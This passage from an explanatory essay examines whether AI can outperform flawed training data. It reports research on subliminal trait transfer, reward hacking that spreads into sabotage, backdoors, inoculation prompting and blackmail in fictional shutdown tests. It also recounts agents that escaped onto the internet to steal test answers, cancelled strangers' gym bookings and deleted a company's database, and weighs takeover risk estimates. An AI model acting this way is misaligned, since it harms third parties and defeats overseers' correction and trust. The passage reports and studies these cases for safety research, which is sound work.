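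2. They ask the teacher to generate sequences of numbers, and filter out anything that refers to the trait.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on about 10,000 of these sequences.
4. They ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

After training, the student names cats more often. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one student as replying "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", although it had trained only on strings like "845, 778, 982".

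A toy example suggests how this is possible. Suppose that raising one adjustable number in the model makes it more likely to write "cat" and, by coincidence, slightly more likely to write a 7 after a 4. The instruction to love cats has the same effect as raising this number, so the teacher's sequences contain a few extra 7s. The simplest way for training to reproduce the extra 7s in the student is to raise the same number, which also makes the student favour cats. A student built on a different model would lack this coincidence and would learn only about 7s.

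This fits two findings that *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises. The transfer works only if teacher and student share a base model, and it depends on the few places in the text where teachers with different traits would have written differently. Hiding those places from the student removes most of the effect.

Skills and backdoors can pass between models this way, as well as preferences such as a liking for cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after it trained on unrelated data from a teacher that was good at it. In the same study, students also picked up backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger. But for one especially complicated skill, the student needed the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible output as well as the text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026)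 describes a student that trained only on its own writing, which another model scored as a judge. The judge's trait could still pass to the student, even though the scores were their only contact.

Some research casts doubt on how much of this matters outside the laboratory. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a finding that the trait disappears if the student's instructions in testing differ from those in training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by adjusting only a small set of added numbers. Its experiments used open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, but the effect has been most reliable on OpenAI's models.

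A person did tell the teacher model to love cats, so the reflection claim still holds in its wide sense. But this does not help a developer who has bought a file of numbers and wants to know whether it is safe to use. Inspecting the file will not show whether it is safe, and the developer needs to know which model generated it.

### Cheating that spreads, and how an instruction can stop it

Developers rarely train a model on insecure code or another model's random numbers, but they very often train models to write programs, with automatic tests as the verifier. A model can sometimes pass the tests by cheating, for example by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. This is called **reward hacking**, which means earning the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

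In a 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to reason about malicious goals, cooperate with people who had harmful aims, and sabotage work when acting as a coding agent. Safety training using ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but it continued to misbehave in agent tasks.

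Wang and colleagues found a weaker version of this at OpenAI. Models that cheated on real coding tasks were more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned. The two groups used different models and training, so it is unclear how often ordinary reward hacking leads to broad misalignment.

Removing every opportunity to cheat would prevent the problem, but the flaws in a verifier are hard to find. **Inoculation prompting** leaves the examples as they are and changes the instruction that comes before them. Tan and colleagues demonstrated it with maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers also used Spanish and capitals when it answered other questions. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the start of each training example and left it out during testing, the model answered in English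 but still often used capitals. When they inoculated against capitals instead, the model answered in lower-case Spanish.

This is probably because the instruction leaves less for training to correct. When a model gives a piece of text probability *p*, training penalises it by −ln *p*. If the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1%, the penalty is about 4.6, and training changes the model considerably to reduce it. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 95%, the penalty is only about 0.05. Following the instruction is enough to produce the Spanish answer, so training doesn't have to make the model speak Spanish in general. A second 2025 paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, gives a mathematical version of this explanation and reports that instructions that elicit the bad behaviour more strongly during training leave less of it afterwards.

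Tan and colleagues applied the method to insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. In each case, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the misalignment that the models showed later, when the instruction was removed. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. An irrelevant instruction did not work, and neither did one that resembled a successful instruction but did not mention flawed code. MacDiarmid and colleagues had a similar result with real coding tasks. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour.

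This explains why insecure code did no harm in the control that gave it an educational purpose. The stated purpose worked as an inoculation. But the protection is incomplete. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misbehaviour in an inoculated model, even though the instruction had not appeared in training and asked only for insecure code. Domingues and colleagues cite further evidence that some remedies hide misalignment, so that a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves when something in the prompt resembles its training.

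Inoculation is consistent with the idea that behaviour comes from what people put in, because the added instruction is also an input. But it shows that an example can't be judged by its content alone. Training on insecure code can make a model hostile, while training on the same code with an instruction to be evil in front of it can leave the model harmless. A developer who removed such instructions to clean up the data would make the model worse.

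### Choosing data to shape behaviour

Controlling the data can still be very effective. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse such questions, but anyone who can download the model can reverse this with more training, typically a few hundred steps or fewer. The researchers instead removed the relevant text before pretraining.

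Their simplest filter discarded any document containing at least two technical terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version, used in the last part of training, passed suspicious documents to a small classifier and kept those it labelled harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered and unfiltered text.

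The filtered models did poorly on questions about the dangerous subjects and as well as the unfiltered model on everything else. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (small pieces of text). The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with the usual safeguards.

Knowledge that people filter out of a small model's training data can therefore stay out of the model. The protection fails if a user puts the information in the prompt or lets the model search for it, because the models could still use facts they had not learned in training. A much more capable model might also infer part of what the filter removed, as Finzi and colleagues' small model inferred the missing part of a table. And a model with bad aims could still cheat or deceive even if it knew nothing about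 viruses.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to influence the aims as well. The internet contains many stories and articles about AI systems that turn against people, and a model that learns to predict this text might also learn that this is how an AI behaves. The researchers pretrained four models, the same size as O'Brien and colleagues', on about 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described well-behaved AI systems in one model's data and badly behaved ones in the other's.

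They tested the models on 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad course of action. The bad option was always tempting. For example, it might let the AI avoid being shut down. The questions were in two sets, and the artificial documents covered the situations in only the first. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
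|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the improvement carried over to situations that the documents had not described. The improvement also lasted after all four models went through the same further training in helpfulness and safety. When both were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Average performance on general tests fell by at most 4 percentage points.

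One result goes against the maxim. After the further training, the model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the model that had not. Tice and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a clearer concept of the bad behaviour, which made the behaviour easier to train away, much as 4chan posts made toxicity easier to correct in the study by Li and colleagues. Other ways of adding the bad documents, however, caused lasting harm.

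Choosing the better of two options in a quiz is much easier than behaving well in realistic tasks. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model. The researchers added 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad documents after pretraining, then trained each model in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the good documents still helped and the bad ones still hurt, but both effects were smaller. On realistic chats, the two models scored about the same on most tests, and both did as well as or better than a model with no extra documents. When the models acted as agents, the documents made no significant difference on average.

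This does not refute Tice and colleagues, who used about 16 times as much artificial text and added it throughout pretraining. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. But in OpenAI's experiment, the documents had less effect as the tests became less like them, and in the tests least like them, further reinforcement learning mattered more.

### Teaching a model the reasons

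The most detailed account of what makes good data work comes from Anthropic's attempt to correct its own models. In 2025 the company found that models from several developers, including its own Claude 4, sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. In one test, the model learns from company emails that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause.

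They considered whether the company had accidentally rewarded this behaviour, and concluded that the main problem was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, almost all of which consisted of conversations where the model could only talk. These conversations were good data and produced good behaviour in conversations, but when the model acted as an agent with access to tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse if the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

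Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy of training on similar scenarios. They generated about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted the temptation and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them, but its average rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions to think about ethics and openness, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of examples, but in the second it also explained why. Training on the second set reduced the rate to about 3%, and almost tripling the amount of data reduced it to about 1%.

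A quite different dataset did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In its conversations, the user faced a moral problem and the assistant only gave advice. The result depended on the quality of that advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, the rate was 19%. Someone labelling the answers only as acceptable or unacceptable might well have seen no difference between the original and rewritten versions.

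In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. Unlike OpenAI's improvements, these survived later reinforcement learning.

Training directly on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but did not improve results on a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never committed blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

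The findings are good evidence that training data can improve a model's behaviour in situations the data does not describe. But the researchers tried many datasets and reported which ones did best, so chance may have slightly inflated the best results. They also could not fully explain why their best methods worked, which makes it hard to predict whether those methods will work on other models.

Later work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion for problems that are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods and data that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But all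 ten problems already had public tests, so the agents could try a method, measure the result and try again.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team had started examining the models' internal activity to investigate such incidents, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

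Lindsey's assessment is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results. They too found that the most obvious training data carried over badly, and they needed many attempts to find better data. But the assessment came from the same company seven months later, when its models had already benefited from those methods. If good data were enough for good behaviour, the company should have had less to investigate after putting so much effort into its data.

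### What to ask about a trained model

If someone claims that a model is safe because its developers used good data, we can ask whether anyone could have predicted its behaviour from that data. The best way to find out is to have people read the data and write down what they expect before they see any test results. In CoinRun, people might have predicted the agent's behaviour by asking which other goals would have earned the same rewards. But few people would have guessed that 10,000 examples of resisting temptation would cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, or that a model would pick up a preference for cats from a list of numbers. If such predictions keep failing, good data is weak evidence of good behaviour, and we have to rely on tests instead.

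How much a test can show depends on how it differs from the training. Developers should be able to say whether they trained on similar scenarios, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. If the safety training consisted of chats, the test should include tasks in which the model uses tools. It should measure several kinds of misbehaviour separately, since training on insecure code had no effect on the usual eight questions but a clear effect on discrimination. It should also include prompts that resemble the training data, in case a remedy has only hidden the problem. Comparing the model with one trained on the same prompts but different answers helps to show what caused any change. OpenAI's researchers add that training on documents about AI safety might only make a model better at recognising tests, which would improve its score but not its behaviour elsewhere.

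A model that behaves well in all of 300 randomly chosen scenarios probably misbehaves in less than 1% of scenarios of the same kind, but this calculation does not apply to other kinds. Claude Opus 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the blackmail tests, and Kutasov and colleagues wrote that they still could not rule out harmful actions in situations their tests did not cover.

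## Checking whether flawed output means low danger

Someone could accept that models sometimes do better than their training data and sometimes do things nobody intended, but still say that a system that makes so many mistakes can't be very dangerous. We can test this harmlessness step separately by granting that the output is flawed and asking what follows.

The word "garbage" doesn't distinguish between three properties of a system: its accuracy (how often its answers are right), its capability (how well it can carry out a plan), and its aims (the results it tends to work towards, whether or not anyone intended them). Low accuracy implies low danger only if it also makes the system incapable or gives it good aims, and it often does neither.

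### Making mistakes and getting things done

An inaccurate system can still carry out a plan if it can tell when a step has failed and try again. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and an AI agent gets each one wrong 10% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the plan, the agent succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9^20). But if it notices each failure and can try each step up to three times, all three attempts at a step fail only once in 1,000, assuming the failures are independent. The plan then succeeds about 98% of the time.

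Many harmful activities allow retries. A hacker who guesses a wrong password can guess again, and the login page shows whether each guess is right. Fraud can be profitable even when it rarely succeeds. If an email fools one reader in 1,000, a criminal who sends a million of them will find about 1,000 victims.

Flawed output is better evidence of low danger when a plan allows only one attempt. If a system had to deceive its overseers 20 times in a row, and they would shut it down after the first slip, its chance of success would again be 12%. Its flaws would protect people, but only if somebody was watching and acted on what they saw.

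In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, found both mistakes and high capability in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. But it also completed some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested before, so anyone who judged it by its mistakes alone would have underestimated it. METR still thought it probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

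Accuracy doesn't make a system safe either. A program that predicts which pensioners will believe a fake call from their bank does more harm the more often it is right.

### Wrong objectives as bad input

When Mellin explained the maxim in 1957, a sloppy program counted as garbage. By the same standard, a wrong objective is bad input, so the maxim implies bad results. A more capable system will pursue the wrong objective more successfully, so anyone who accepts the maxim has a reason to worry about capable machines.

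Wiener's 1960 article gives the example of a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum production. Suppose each bottle costs 10 cents to make and sells for 20, and customers will buy up to a million a month. A weak control system that makes 900,000 bottles a month earns the owner $90,000. A better one that makes a million earns $100,000. One that makes three million spends $300,000 but sells only a million bottles for $200,000, so it loses $100,000 a month.

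The objective was wrong from the start, but it did no harm while the system was weak, and each improvement made the owner richer. The owner could reasonably have taken those profits as evidence that the objective was sound.

In Wiener's version, the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. With these numbers, he would have lost $600,000 by then and filled his warehouses with 12 million unsold bottles. He could have switched the factory off at any time, but he lacked the information to know that he should. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with working muscles fall over because their bodies send no reliable signals about their position.

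Wiener's other example was a machine that learns when to launch missiles. No one could train it on real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Its makers would have to use war games, and the machine would learn to win by their rules. Suppose a game awards 10 points for each enemy base destroyed and deducts one point for each city lost. Destroying 10 bases and losing 20 cities would score 80 points, while keeping the peace would score nothing. Wiener warned that such a machine could win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything its country cared about, including survival. This could happen even if the records of the games were accurate, because the error is in the scoring.

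AI researchers often call this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an excerpt from the book *God AI*, Walsh (2026) applies the story to giving an advanced AI a poorly thought out prompt, with potentially disastrous consequences. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had used the comparison earlier. In an article from the Future of Life Institute, he describes a robot that has the wrong objective and "pursues it brilliantly to the destruction of mankind". The same article gives the hypothetical example of a household robot that cooks the cat because someone asks for a high-protein dinner and there is no meat in the house.

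Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, worries about the steps a system takes toward its goal. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems' main concern at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". Hinton thinks a system might derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people, even if nobody gave it a malicious goal. Samuel called such subgoals subsidiary intentions and found them reassuring because they followed from the programmer's wishes.

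The cat and the missiles are imaginary, but *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes recent real cases on a smaller scale. In July 2026 OpenAI asked an unreleased model to attempt a hacking test, and the model broke out onto the internet and into another company's systems to steal the answers. In a case from August, an agent asked to book a gym class found the class full and worked out how to cancel other people's reservations. Both systems did the task, and an evaluator who counted only completed tasks would have given them full marks. Schneier and Raghavan propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions depart from what the person meant.

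A modern language model has learned a lot about what people want, so it would probably know not to cook the cat, and the crudest misunderstandings are less likely. But a model can know what people want and still not act on it, and developers cannot list every restriction in advance.

A false statement can do as much damage as a wrong objective. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because the tests were set up wrongly, Claude was actually on the open internet, and despite the bad input it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

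Anthropic at first played down what the incident implied about Claude's aims. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a critic's complaint that the company wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, a position it later withdrew. The distinction matters for preventing another incident, since a network setting is much easier to fix than a model's aims, but it made no difference to the organisations that Claude broke into.

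### When the output really is poor

A system with mediocre abilities and no harmful aims can still do a lot of damage if people trust it too much. Suppose an engineer makes a mistake in 1% of designs and a colleague who checks them catches 90% of the mistakes, so one design in 1,000 goes out with a fault. The firm replaces the engineer with an AI system that makes mistakes in 2% of designs. The designs look professional, so the colleague starts to skim them and catches only 10% of the mistakes, and 18 designs in 1,000 now go out with a fault.

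The error rate has doubled, but the number of faulty designs has risen 18-fold, mostly because of the colleague. Even if the system were as accurate as the engineer, nine designs in 1,000 would be faulty. This is the "garbage in, gospel out" version of the maxim. Poor output is more dangerous when people trust it, because they do not take the precautions they would take with a system they distrusted.

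In April 2026, according to Schneier and Raghavan, an AI agent ran into a problem during a routine task at a company, tried to fix it by itself, and ended up deleting the company's database and all of its backups. The agent could do this without superhuman ability because it had access to both the database and the backups, and nobody stopped it in time.

Schneier and Raghavan note that ordinary software usually fails by freezing or crashing, while agents increasingly fail by carrying on. A program that stops with an error message may waste a few hours of the user's time. The agent was capable enough to continue after its first difficulty, but not accurate enough to see that its solution was worse than the problem. A moderately capable system may be the most dangerous for this kind of accident, because a weaker agent would have given up and a better one would have left the database alone.

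People could in principle cause a catastrophe with AI systems that never become as good as a competent professional. Firms might replace experts with them because the savings are immediate and the consequences fall on customers, who had no say. There would then be fewer experts to notice mistakes, and their successors would have learned the job from the same systems. Officials might approve new systems based on test scores and reports written by other AI systems. If they connected one of these new systems to a nuclear warning network, a single false alarm could start a war.

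This scenario is unlikely, since people would have to ignore many visible failures along the way. But it doesn't require a machine to outwit anyone, so it could happen even if AI can never exceed its training data.

### How much reassurance limited capability gives

Limited capability lowers some risks. A system that cannot plan a long operation, hide what it is doing or recover from setbacks is unlikely to take control of anything important, whatever its aims. Outside evaluators have relied on this argument when assessing Anthropic's models.

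Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, makes eight main claims in its argument about misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Others concern how likely the models are to be badly misaligned, and whether safeguards would limit the damage if they were.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had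 left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions.

METR's conclusion resembles the harmlessness step, but the reasoning is different. The reviewers based it on evidence about what particular models could do at a particular time, not on flaws in the training data, and they did not suggest that the models' limits were permanent.

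The reason a risk estimate is low matters. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 1% chance that it could act on them successfully if nobody intervened, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of acting successfully and nothing else changes, the risk is 2.5%, 50 times as high. If the original estimate had been low because the model almost certainly had good aims, the same increase in capability would have mattered much less.

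The limits on what models can do seem to be changing. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its own risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" that year.

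METR also looked at a different danger, that AI systems might speed up AI research, and this time Anthropic gave it much more information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

Models' limits are also getting harder to identify. When a model passes nearly every task in a test, evaluators learn only that its ability is at least that high, whereas failures would show them some of what it cannot do. METR had this problem with Mythos 5 and said it would need more hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the abilities that matter for AI research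 were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and behaviour will change suddenly as models get larger.

Measuring a model's aims is harder still. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training improved a model's behaviour or only taught it to do well on the tests. It can even be hard to find out what a model has already done. Anthropic's first search for security tests that had gone wrong covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a whole set in which Claude had internet access. The company didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August, when it was collecting transcripts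 to show METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Better data could make systems more accurate, which should reduce accidents like the deleted database, as long as people don't respond by giving the systems more power and checking them less. But it could also increase the danger from a system with bad aims, because a system that makes fewer mistakes is better at achieving its aims.

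### Better reasons for thinking the risk is low

The harmlessness step is a bad argument, but its conclusion could still be true, as the conclusion of the argument about fish and whales was. There are other reasons to doubt that AI will destroy or overpower humanity, and they would hold even if every training example were perfect.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts first sets out the case for worry in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, their goals will probably be very bad for people, and systems with such goals would probably take control of the future. Grace then looks for gaps in each step.

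One gap is in the idea of pursuing a goal. A system that always did whatever would best achieve its goal would have a reason to seize any resource that might help. A thermostat of this kind might build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. But a system can be useful without working this way. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple rules about what to do in each situation. It would tidy the house without looking for strange new ways to do it, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded. Customers might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unexpected ways.

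Events since 2022 have weakened this argument but not refuted it. Grace thought demand might be mostly for systems that transform an input in a known way, as an image generator does, but companies now sell agents that pursue a goal over many steps. The agent that cancelled strangers' gym reservations also found the kind of strange new method that the tidying robot would not find. Still, it was only trying to book a class, which is very different from trying to control everything that might affect the booking.

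Grace also questions whether a system's values have to match ours exactly. People's values differ, and most of us would not consider it a catastrophe if someone with slightly different values had more influence over the future. Society also gets tolerable behaviour from people with terrible values by making it against their interests to behave badly, although this might work less well on something more capable than a person. If there is some room for error, showing that developers can't align AI perfectly is not enough to show that it is dangerous. The danger also depends on how close they can get and how close they need to get, and nobody knows either.

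They might get quite close, because learning from examples can work very well. Some writers argue that human values are fragile, since leaving out one component, such as our dislike of boredom, could produce a horrible future. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but programs that learn from photographs of faces almost never do. Likewise, someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a system that learned them from many examples might not.

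This is almost the opposite of "garbage in, garbage out", since it depends on the data being good enough to learn from. Grace makes an important exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its developers wanted until it is free to act on its own. Such a system's real values could be almost anything, however well it imitated people.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book and raises a different objection, that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a plague. People could stop it at each of these steps. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI systems could check everything a more powerful one writes for signs of plotting.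 By the time a superintelligence exists, there may be billions of other capable AI agents that could help people resist it.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers would not know how to keep those other agents on humanity's side, and the agents might cooperate with one another instead. Kraus replies that alignment might be easier than they think, and need not be perfect to prevent such a conspiracy. METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring are a reminder that companies have not always built the defences they could.

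Kraus also doubts that there will be a sharp break between systems too weak to do serious harm and the first one strong enough to kill everyone. If progress is gradual, developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer, and can learn from failures that people survive. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail, because methods that worked on weaker systems may not work on the first one that could kill everyone. Kraus considers the question open and thinks the uncertainty is a reason for concern as well as doubt, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

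The public and governments may also react before it is too late. In the story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis by the time it finishes training, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no meaningful regulations exist. Kraus called these assumptions unrealistic. Less than a year after the review appeared, Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude's help. By then, outside evaluators were examining Anthropic's models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed some of their training to work on safety. According to Cotra, they slowed down after a series of incidents in which models had misbehaved.

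## Checking estimates of AI risk by the same principle

Sceptics also use "garbage in, garbage out" against people who warn about AI. They argue that a probability of catastrophe, or a forecast of when AI will overtake human researchers, is calculated from guesses, so nobody should believe it.

The maxim fits a formula that multiplies six guesses better than it fits machine learning. A system that learns from data can average out random errors or test its answers, but the formula can do neither. As with the programs Mellin described in 1957, correct arithmetic will not repair bad inputs.

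### Carlsmith's six probabilities

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. Carlsmith, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, split the scenario into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. The table also shows how the estimate changes if every input moves by ten percentage points, capped at 100%.

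| Step | Carlsmith's input | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
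| Some of them do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six multiplied together** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

An error of ten percentage points is small for a guess about 2070, but errors of that size make the highest result nearly eight times the lowest. Carlsmith's tests with low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and even the central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

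If each input were equally likely to be ten points too high or too low, and the errors were independent, all six would be wrong in the same direction only about 3% of the time (2 in 64). But Carlsmith chose all six himself, so shared errors are a real possibility. He acknowledged that he mostly discussed the subject with people who already worried about it.

Carlsmith also gave three cautions about multiplying steps like these. The first is that people may not fully imagine the earlier steps having happened when they estimate a later one. Suppose a traveller's first flight is late on 20% of trips, and she misses her connection on 20% of trips. Multiplying these gives a 4% chance of both. But if she misses the connection on 80% of the trips when the first flight is late, the chance of both is 16%.

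The number of steps can matter too. Someone reluctant to go above 80% for any step will get 26% from six steps and 7% from twelve, even if both lists describe the same scenario. Carlsmith tried a version with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

Finally, AI systems could take power even if one of the steps were false, for example if somebody built them out of curiosity without a strong incentive. The product of the steps' probabilities is therefore a lower bound, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to allow for this.

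### The dispute over AI 2027

The formula in a forecast of AI progress can be as doubtful as the inputs. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. They later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

They supported the story with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extrapolated AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes people.

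In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of this model. One target was a curve that the forecasters considered about 45% likely to be the right kind. It started with a time horizon of 15 minutes, which doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Even an infinite number of doublings would then take only:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

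The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, wherever it starts. titotal pointed out that on this curve, even an AI that could only do tasks lasting a nanosecond would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, for which the forecasters gave no range of uncertainty. At 5%, the limit would be 90 months instead of 45.

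This was a fault in the program by Mellin's standard, because better measurements of current AI would hardly have helped. titotal also showed that several other curves fitted the past data well but gave very different forecasts. This is the same problem as underspecification in a trained model.

The forecasters replied that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They agreed that many curves fit the data, and acknowledged a bug in the code that calculated how much AI was speeding up research. Fixing the bug delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about nine months. That fix and other corrections, most of them prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median date with one forecaster's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters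 paid each critic $500.

They kept the accelerating curve, however, and said they should have given it more weight. They argued mainly that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve has to reach infinity at some point. This is a reason to expect some kind of acceleration, but it does not show that each doubling should take 10% less time.

### How the forecast compares with events

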